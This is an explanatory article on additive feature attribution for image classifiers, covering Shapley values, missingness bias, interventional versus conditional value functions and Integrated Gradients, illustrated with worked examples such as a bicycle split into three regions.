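# Additive feature attribution for image classifiers, and how to judge whether it is faithful

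## What an attribution map claims about a classifier

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or regions of the image, and the result usually appears as a heatmap over the image. The methods are post hoc, meaning they work on an already trained model. Demand for them has come from medicine, law and finance, where a doctor or a judge has to decide how far to trust a model too complicated to interpret directly. A hospital might want to know whether a classifier that finds disease in X-rays relies on the lungs or on a watermark in the corner.

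Dozens of such methods exist, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% of the participants they interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. Some of the disagreement is approximation error, but much of it arises because the methods compute different quantities, which they then display in the same colours.

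### The output and the units

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one number for each class. The raw numbers, called logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An attribution method explains a single number, so the user must choose a class and whether to explain its logit or its probability. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026), Sarpong and Commey work with the logit and ask every study to state which output it explains.

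Whether an attribution map explains a logit or a probability can decide whether two regions seem to act together. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the logit for "bicycle" is 4 below the other class's logit when neither of two regions is visible. Each region raises the "bicycle" logit by 2, whether or not the other is visible, so the regions contribute to it separately. But the probability of "bicycle" rises from about 0.02 with neither region to 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both, so the second region revealed appears to add almost four times as much as the first.

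Attribution methods also differ in the units they score. The smallest unit is the pixel, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them. Other methods score square patches or superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels treated as one region. Some calculations are possible only with coarser units because they try every set of units, and d units have 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for this at about 20 units. Pixel and superpixel scores can't be compared unless the study states how it grouped the pixels.

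### A bicycle in three regions

We can divide a photograph of a bicycle into three regions, with one wheel in A, the other in B and the frame in C. The output to explain is the probability of the class "bicycle". For any set S of regions, the value function v(S) is the model's output when we keep the regions in S and replace the rest of the picture using a baseline. The baseline may be a fixed image, such as uniform grey, or a rule, such as averaging the output over fillings drawn from other photographs.

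In this example, v(S) is 0.1, plus 0.6 if S contains both wheels, plus 0.2 if S contains the frame. The baseline therefore gets 0.1 and the whole photograph gets 0.9. Adding one wheel without the other doesn't change the output. The 0.6 is an interaction, which is a joint effect of several regions that differs from the sum of the effects each has alone. The frame isn't part of any interaction, because it adds 0.2 whatever else is visible.

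Finding v for all eight sets means querying the model on eight pictures, only one of which is the original photograph. The others may lie off the data manifold, a problem that affects nearly every method. The data manifold is, loosely, the set of images that the process behind the data produces. For a classifier of photographs, these are the images a camera records. A wheel floating among grey patches lies off the manifold, and nothing in training determined how the classifier responds to it. Sarpong and Commey call the model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation. The value 0.1 for a single wheel correctly describes the model's response to this strange picture, but it may be a poor guide to how the model treats a wheel in an ordinary one. An input can also lie off the manifold without visible patches. For example, if two features always take equal values in the data, changing only one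 of them produces an input that the data never contain.

### Scores that add up

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define an additive attribution through a simple stand-in for the classifier:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here M is the number of regions, z_i is 1 if region i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ_i is the attribution score of region i. The constant φ_0 is the value of g with every region absent. Together, the scores form the attribution map. The definition means that each region contributes the same amount to g whichever other regions are present.

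The formula does not guarantee that the scores sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee treat that as an additional property, local accuracy, which requires g to equal the model's output when every region is present. If φ_0 is the output on the baseline, local accuracy is equivalent to completeness, which means that the scores sum to the model's output on the image minus its output on the baseline. For the bicycle, that difference is 0.8. LIME, a widely used method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked images, has the additive form but is not guaranteed to be complete with its usual settings.

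The two most obvious ways of scoring a region both fail completeness here. Erasing each region alone from the whole photograph gives 0.6 for each wheel and 0.2 for the frame, a total of 1.4, because this method counts the interaction twice. Adding each region alone to the baseline gives 0 for each wheel and 0.2 for the frame, a total of 0.2, because this method leaves out the interaction.

The Shapley value settles the matter by averaging. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the joint payoff of a cooperative game among the players. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution to v over all orders in which the regions can enter the picture. Three regions have six orders:

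| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages sum to 0.8, as completeness requires. Grouping the orders by which regions precede region i gives the usual formula, in which N is the set of all d regions:

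$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For wheel A, the empty set and the set {B, C} each have weight 1/3, and {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6. A adds 0.6 when B is already present and nothing otherwise, so its score is 0.6/6 + 0.6/3 = 0.3.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the scores sum to the whole gain; interchangeable regions receive equal scores; a region that never changes v receives zero; and the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. The bicycle example shows why these conditions suffice. Its value function is a constant plus two blocks, one that adds 0.6 when both wheels are present and one that adds 0.2 when the frame is present. In the wheels' block, the frame changes nothing, so it must get zero, and the wheels are interchangeable,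 so they must split the 0.6 evenly. Every value function can be written as a constant plus blocks like these, some with negative amounts, and the Shapley value divides each block's amount equally among the regions in it.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same rule from local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness gives an absent feature a score of zero. Consistency means that if one model replaces another and a region's contribution rises or stays the same whatever else is present, the region's score must not fall. These properties determine a unique set of scores only for a given v, so uniqueness is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. Filling absent regions with blur instead of grey changes v, and the same properties then determine a different set of scores.

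The 0.3 is an average over situations in which wheel A contributes 0.6 and situations in which it contributes 0, so it is not the wheel's contribution in any one of them. Erasing the wheel from the photograph lowers the output by 0.6, and adding it to the bare baseline leaves the output unchanged. The score also describes only the classifier and gives no information about what makes an object a bicycle. Sarpong and Commey report finding applied papers that misread scores on both points, as well as the belief that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score.

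The additive stand-in built from these scores matches v on four of the eight sets: the empty set, the frame alone, the two wheels, and the whole image. On the other four, each of which contains exactly one wheel, it is too high by 0.3. Different scores could spread the error but not remove it. In any additive g, the value for both wheels plus the value for neither equals the sum of the values for each wheel alone. In v, the first sum is larger by 0.6. The errors on the four sets without the frame have to make up this difference, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. The map doesn't show this error, because a classifier in which each wheel added 0.3 by itself would receive the same three scores.

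### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg warned that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where faithfulness has legal consequences. Suppose a classifier recognised bicycles by the tarmac underneath them. A map that highlighted the wheels would satisfy most people even though it was wrong, and the correct map, which highlighted the road, would look to them like a bug.

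Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. Researchers usually compare the explanation with human annotations or ask people for their judgment, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The pointing game makes this comparison for images by checking whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Researchers sometimes present a good result as evidence of faithfulness, but it is evidence only if the classifier relies on what is inside the box.

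Nobody has a correct map to compare against, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies such as the insertion and deletion tests, which add or remove pixels in order of score and record the output. The definition of faithfulness has held up better than the methods for measuring it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, but reports that the proxies rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

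### The choices behind a map

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices, and argue that no method escapes making at least some of them. Two families do most of the work in additive attribution for images. Path integrals, of which Integrated Gradients is the best known, add up the classifier's gradient along a route from the baseline to the image. Local surrogates, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, fit a linear model to the outputs on many masked copies of the image. They fix different items on the list:

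| Choice | Question it settles | Path integrals | Local surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a region to be absent? | Not needed: the method uses gradients along a route, not outputs for sets of regions | Fixed: it supplies the outputs that the linear model has to fit |
| Reference | Compared with what? | Fixed: the starting point of the route | Fixed: the filling for masked regions |
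| Path | By what route from baseline to image? | Fixed: usually a straight line | Not needed |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images count as near, and how heavily? | Not chosen separately: the route determines the images | Fixed: the masks and their weights |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network's layers? | Not needed | Not needed |

Methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation follow the conservation rule. They distribute the output backwards, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant.

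A toy case in the survey shows that changing the baseline alone can change the scores. For the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2 when the baseline is (0, 0). When the baseline is (1, 0), the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second input changes between the baseline and the point. Similarly, in the example of the two wheels, if the baseline picture already contained wheel A, wheel B would receive the entire 0.6. Neither this answer nor the earlier one would be an error.

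Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe both families as fitting a linear function to the classifier in some neighbourhood of the image. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure misfit. Integrated Gradients uses copies of the image scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1, which lie on the straight line from an all-zero baseline to the image, and it matches gradients. LIME and KernelSHAP use randomly masked copies with different weights, and they minimise squared error in the output. The paper also proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits over one neighbourhood, there is another over which its worst error is at least the distance between the classifier and the best simple approximation to it. For the bicycle, that distance is the 0.15 found above if absolute error is the measure.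 The Shapley scores fit one group of four sets perfectly but have errors of 0.3 on the rest. If the classifier is itself linear, the distance is zero, so the theorem does not imply any error.

The five choices are not quite a complete list. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) classify 26 methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Their scheme covers only methods that work by removal, so it has no place for a path or a conservation rule. But it does treat the summary as a separate choice. Erasing one region at a time and averaging over all orders can use the same classifier, photograph and v, yet give wheel A scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Sarpong and Commey cover the explained output and the sampling of sets only in a separate checklist for authors.

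Their survey is also more reliable on these choices than on other people's theorems. It credits Han and colleagues with showing that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep, but the theorem they proved is about neighbourhoods. The survey summarises *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) even more loosely, as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions and that disagreement between methods is therefore mathematically unavoidable. The original theorem does not compare methods. It applies to any method that is complete and also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. A user who sees only the scores may want to infer how the output would respond to changing a given feature near the input. If the class of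 possible models is moderately rich, as it is for ordinary neural networks, the theorem shows that the user has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing.

SHAP (the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP) and Integrated Gradients both meet the two conditions, so the result applies to both, and would do so even if they always agreed. The result does not cover every method. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. The richness condition also matters for gradients. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), the gradient at one input is uninformative about the model's behaviour elsewhere if the model could be any polynomial, but becomes informative if the possible models have smooth and bounded gradients.

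## Choosing what stands in for a removed region

The bicycle's scores depend on what fills the removed regions, and many classifiers leave no way round choosing a filling. A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so it can't process a picture with a hole in it, and somebody has to decide what goes in the hole. These are the usual candidates:

| Filling | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
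|---|---|---|
| Black | Inputs near zero have little effect in a very simple network | The argument fails once the network adds constants of its own, and a black tyre scores almost nothing because painting it black changes almost nothing |
| Mean colour of the dataset | It favours no extreme colour | It leaves flat patches with sharp edges |
| Random colours or noise | Averaging over many draws removes the dependence on any one colour | It adds textures that photographs rarely contain |
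| Blur | It keeps the local colours and softens the edges | It leaves some of the evidence in place |
| Content from other photographs | The pasted content is realistic by itself | The seams are not, and the new content may be evidence for another class |
| Inpainting by a generative model | The whole picture can look plausible | The generative model may paint the removed object back in, and it makes errors of its own |

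### Missingness bias

The objections in the table matter more if classifiers react strongly to odd patches. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this reaction in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They took 10,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels a few at a time. They removed the patches in random order, or started with those that a saliency map marked as most or least important. For a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, they painted the removed patches black. They compared it with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, which can process an image with patches left out entirely.

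As Jain and colleagues blacked out more patches, the ResNet's predictions became concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. Jain and colleagues called this distortion missingness bias.

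Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel made little difference to the results. Blur reduced the bias without eliminating it, but the team could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred photograph. So blur may do better partly because it removes less information, and a wheel could get a low score simply because it still looks like a wheel when blurred. The bias also appeared in the other convolutional networks they tried, and when they used superpixels instead of square patches, though very large patches weakened it.

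The bias also affects attribution maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, the rankings from two colours agreed hardly better than random rankings would, and deleting the top-ranked patches changed the prediction no faster than deleting random ones. These results come from networks trained with only random crops and flips as augmentation. A network trained on partly covered images would probably do better, because the bias shrank a good deal when they retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out.

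### Classifiers that can do without a patch

Retraining on masked images produces a second network, which may rely on different parts of the image than the first. If it does, an explanation of the second network does not explain the first. This problem does not arise if the network in use was itself trained on masked images.

A vision transformer can leave patches out without retraining. It cuts the image into patches, turns each one into a token (a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position), and passes the tokens through layers of attention. These layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete the tokens of the removed patches. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the transformer's predictions remained spread over the classes and often did not change when large parts of the image were removed. When a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the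 old one.

The same paper reports that LIME's scores for this transformer are perfectly consistent across fill colours. They have to be, since no colour enters the calculation, so the consistency doesn't show that the scores are right. Ordinary training also never includes inputs with half their tokens missing. However, retraining the transformer with half of its tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the transformer already handled missing tokens about as well as a network trained on them. Part of the advantage comes from the architecture, because a transformer with blacked-out patches also showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than one with dropped tokens. Dropping tokens is also imprecise, because if a superpixel covers only a corner of a patch, removing it also removes the rest of the patch.

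More recent work is less reassuring about transformers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer trained to find tumours in brain scans. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the prediction flipped from "tumor" to "healthy" with the tumour still in plain view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are equal. On chest X-rays they found:

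| Treatment of removed patches | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Black patches | 0.170 |
| Transformer that masks its attention to the removed patches | 0.150 |
| Mean pixel value | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.027 |
| Linear correction of the outputs | 0.009 |

Masking attention has much the same effect as dropping tokens, so the remedy that worked on ImageNet helped very little here. Filling the removed region with mean values helped on the X-rays but gave inconsistent results across datasets.

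The linear correction in the last row is MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues propose. It leaves the classifier unchanged and replaces its logit vector z for a masked image with Wz + b. The matrix W and vector b are trained on pairs of masked and clean images, with the class that the model predicts on the clean image as the target. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate W and b for each masking rate. They argue that because such a simple correction works, missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the outputs and doesn't require computationally intensive retraining. However, fine-tuning still did best on the brain scans.

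"Works" here means only that the class frequencies match, which is a weak requirement. A classifier that ignored the masked images and guessed classes at the right frequencies would have a divergence of zero. Some of the shift may also be legitimate, because random masking covers some tumours, and a perfect classifier would then predict "healthy" more often. But covered tumours can't explain all of the shift, since it persisted when the team left the central patches most likely to contain the tumour unmasked.

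The correction can also change an attribution map only in limited ways. Suppose the explained output is a logit and the same W and b are used for all masks. Each corrected logit is then a weighted sum of the original logits plus a constant. By Shapley's condition on weighted sums, the corrected map is a weighted sum of the original maps for the different classes, with the same weights for every region. If the black patches have garbled those maps, combining them can repair only some of the damage. Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP rank features better on the corrected model for the brain scans, but those rankings would describe a hospital's classifier only if the hospital also used the correction.

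### Drawing the missing pixels from the data

A user who distrusts any single filling can average over many. There are two standard ways to draw them, and they define two different value functions. The interventional value draws the removed pixels from the data regardless of the kept ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the kept pixels of the image, X_S̄ for the remaining pixels of another image drawn at random, and E for the average over such draws. The conditional value draws the removed pixels given the kept ones, so it averages the output over only those real images that agree with the original on S:

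$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Pasting in content from random photographs estimates the interventional value, while inpainting is an attempt to estimate the conditional value. Using a fixed black image is a special case of the interventional approach with only one image to draw from, and Sarpong and Commey call the result the single-reference value. Interventional values are also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". The two value functions are equal if all features are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

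Suppose that a bicycle's frame and both wheels always appear together in the data. A perfect inpainting model would then restore the whole bicycle from any one region, and v would be 0.9 for every set except the empty one. If the empty set still gets 0.1, each of the three regions has a Shapley value of 0.8/3, or about 0.27, whereas grey patches gave each wheel 0.3 and the frame 0.2. The same classifier that needed both wheels with grey patches now needs only one.

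Nobody can compute the conditional value exactly for photographs, because no second photograph has the same pixels in region A. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2021) proposes approximating it by training either a generative model that fills in the missing features or a model that predicts v(S) directly. Either way, the extra model's errors affect the scores.

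### Two pixels that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reduce the disagreement to an example with two binary pixels. The pixels are always equal, so the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half of the time. The classifier is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores the second pixel, and the image to explain is (1, 1).

A second classifier makes the example harder:

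$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\,x_1(1 - x_2)$$

The extra term is zero whenever the pixels are equal, so g has the same output as f on every real input. On (1, 0), which never occurs, f gives 1 and g gives 11. The table has the value functions for both classifiers and the Shapley values that follow from them:

| | f, interventional | f, conditional | g, interventional | g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
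| v with neither pixel kept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with pixel 1 kept | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| v with pixel 2 kept | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of pixel 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Score of pixel 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 0.25 |

For f, the two value functions differ only when pixel 2 is the only pixel we keep. The interventional draw then sets pixel 1 to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0.5. The conditional draw keeps the two pixels equal, so pixel 1 and the output are both 1. Under the conditional value function, pixel 2 adds 0.5 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, for an average of 0.25.

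For g, the problem arises when we keep pixel 1 and draw pixel 2 at random. Half of the draws produce the impossible input (1, 0), where g is 11, and the other half produce (1, 1), where g is 1, so the average is 6. Pixel 1 therefore adds 5.5 when it enters first and 0.5 when it enters second, so its score is 3. Pixel 2 adds nothing when it enters first and subtracts 5 when it enters second, so its score is −2.5.

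The scores in each column add up to 0.5, so every column is complete. But the size of the interventional scores for g comes from an output of 11 that no user will ever see, and these scores differ greatly from those for f, even though f and g behave identically in practice. The conditional scores are the same for both classifiers, but they give half the credit to a pixel that f never uses. A user can't both avoid impossible inputs and ensure that unused pixels get a score of zero.

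Averaging over more baselines dilutes the response to impossible inputs but doesn't remove it. With the fixed baseline (0, 0), the scores for g are 6 and −5, and with the baseline (1, 1) they are both zero. The interventional scores are exactly the average of these two results.

The extra term in g is contrived, but the ResNet that classified masked photographs as crosswords is a real classifier with the same defect. Its performance on ordinary photographs did not indicate how it would classify photographs with patches removed.

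### True to the model or true to the data

Frye and colleagues argue for on-manifold values starting from classifiers like f and g. When features depend on one another, real inputs satisfy constraints such as x₁ = x₂. Adding terms that vanish whenever the constraints hold changes a model's formula but none of its outputs on real data. Frye and colleagues conclude that the formula is a poor guide to what the model depends on, and that two models with identical behaviour on the data should get identical explanations. They also point out that someone can alter an off-manifold explanation by changing the model only on inputs that never occur in the data.

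Their second argument concerns a perfect classifier, one whose output is the true probability p(y | x) of a label y given the image. Averaging this output over all the real ways to complete the kept pixels gives the probability of the label given those pixels alone:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

Under the conditional value, a region therefore gets credit for how well it predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, with a random forest that predicts whether a person has taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as the use of mushrooms or ecstasy. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values from the accuracies of those forests. The results agreed with the on-manifold scores of the original forest, averaged over the data. With only ten binary features,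 they could draw conditional samples straight from the survey, which isn't possible with photographs. Training a network on masked images comes close to choosing the conditional value, because the network's best possible prediction for a masked image is also p(y | x_S).

The same formula can also be used as an objection, because it no longer includes the classifier. Two perfect classifiers that use different pixels would get the same scores, but a user who wants to know which pixels each classifier uses needs the scores to show that difference.

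Janzing and colleagues had already argued for the other side, on causal grounds. The inputs of a program cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a value and leave the others as they would have been. The average output is the interventional value. We don't need to know how the features came to be correlated. On this view, giving credit to pixel 2 of f is a mistake. It breaks none of Shapley's conditions, because those are about v, and keeping pixel 2 does change the conditional v. But the user cares about f. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value and used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues hold that the interventional value was the right quantity to begin with, and that attempts to improve the approximation make SHAP worse.

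The causal argument is convincing for f but much less so for g. Lowering pixel 2 alone would raise g's output by 10, but this matters only if the classifier could ever receive such an input.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each value function is right for some purpose. Their example of being true to the model is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each function, and then replaced up to ten of them with their population means, highest-ranked first. The predicted log odds of default fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the other. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score of feature i is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is also how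 much the log odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. Still, the experiment shows that an applicant who asks which entries affected the bank's prediction needs interventional scores.

An experiment on being true to the data used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene out of a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones because they spread the credit over the group, which is what a biologist choosing genes for further tests would want. However, interventional scores did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. If the goal is to learn about the data,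 fitting a different model may be better than using conditional scores.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit even though the model had no access to it, and the scores of the other features shrank. They think this can help detect bias, because it can reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its designers left out.

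*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) defines attribution so that a score is valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out LIME and the usual sampling versions of SHAP. Li and Ting grant that these methods address another objective, explaining the model's behaviour over the whole input space, but say that it has few practical applications. Their own method compares how common a feature's value is among inputs the model assigns to the predicted class with how common it is among all other inputs. It looks at one feature at a time and never queries the model on an altered input, so it would give two pixels that are always equal the same score even if the model used only one of them. They also suggest replacing the model's predictions with the true labels, which would explain the data without a classifier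 and so have no bearing on faithfulness.

The interventional value is better suited to judging faithfulness, because it is always zero for a pixel that the classifier ignores. Its weakness is that we can't tell from a score of −2.5 whether the classifier responded to the pixel or to the impossible picture. How much this matters depends on the region. Cutting a wheel out of a bicycle leaves a picture unlike any real photograph. But many X-rays have no watermark, so filling a watermarked corner from one of them gives an image much like those the classifier was built for. If the output then falls, there is little reason to attribute the drop to the filling.

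## Computing scores by integrating gradients along a path

We tried every set of the three regions of the bicycle, but a photograph with 50,000 pixels has too many sets of pixels to try. The gradient takes much less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives all of it. It contains one partial derivative per pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes when we alter that pixel slightly and leave the others alone. In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the coefficients, and multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives reasonable scores, so a natural next step is to try the same with a deep network.

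The trouble is that a gradient describes only small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Image classifiers saturate similarly. Once a classifier's score for "bicycle" is close to its maximum, making a wheel slightly fainter barely changes the score, so the wheel gets a small gradient however much it contributed to the score.

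### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the image. Write x for the image, x′ for the baseline and F for the output to explain. The Integrated Gradients score of pixel i is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline to the full photograph. A pixel's score is the change in its value multiplied by its average gradient along the path. In the tiny network, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is therefore 1/2, and x gets the full score of 2 × 1/2 = 1.

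Completeness follows from the chain rule, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the picture fades in:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the scores on the right. The proof requires F to have a gradient along the line, which Sarpong and Commey list among the method's assumptions. A ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks, but the proof still holds if the line only crosses them. It can fail if the line runs along a kink for some distance.

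A computer replaces the integral with a sum. With m steps, taking the gradient at the middle of each step, the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

We can compute the scores by hand for the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², explained at (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0). Its partial derivatives are x₂² and 2x₁x₂. On the straight line both inputs equal α, so the derivatives become α² and 2α², and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives exact scores of 1/3 and 2/3. With only two steps, we average the gradients at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75 and get 0.3125 and 0.625. These add up to 0.9375, but f rises by 1, so two steps are too few. With ten steps, the shortfall drops from 0.0625 to 0.0025.

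This check is easy to run on a real classifier, because computing F(x) and F(x′) takes one query each. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of gradient calls at 20 to 300, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) cites this range as enough to approximate the integral within 5%. However, the check tests only the total, so it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out. For f = x₁ + 3x₁²(x₁ − x₂), with the same two endpoints, a single midpoint step gives scores of 1.75 and −0.75. These add up to the correct total of 1, but the correct scores are 2 and −1.

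### Other paths, other scores

The completeness proof never uses the fact that the line is straight. We can move from baseline to image along any smooth path γ and define

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′), but the split between features can change completely. For x₁x₂², suppose we first raise x₁ from 0 to 1 and then raise x₂. The output stays at zero while x₂ is zero, so x₁ gets a score of zero and x₂ gets the entire increase.

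| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the last two rows gives the Shapley values, 1/2 each, because these are the two orders in which the features can enter.

If f had no interactions, all paths with the same endpoints would give the same scores. Such a function is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) and so on. The partial derivative for feature i is then the slope of h_i, which depends only on x_i. Integrating it along any path from the baseline to the image gives h_i at the image minus h_i at the baseline, however the other features change along the way. So if two paths with the same endpoints give different scores, and the numerical sums are accurate, the classifier must contain an interaction.

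For two features, we can calculate how much the scores from two paths will differ. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how much one feature alters the effect of the other, and its integral over the area between the paths is the difference in the score of x₁. Here the mixed derivative is 2x₂. Its integral over the triangle below the diagonal is 1/3, which is how much the score of x₁ falls when we replace the straight line with the path that moves x₁ first. (Integrated Hessians, which belongs with the methods for scoring groups, turns mixed derivatives into scores for pairs of features.) Agreement between two paths is weaker evidence about interaction, because paths that cross can enclose areas whose integrals cancel even when the features interact.

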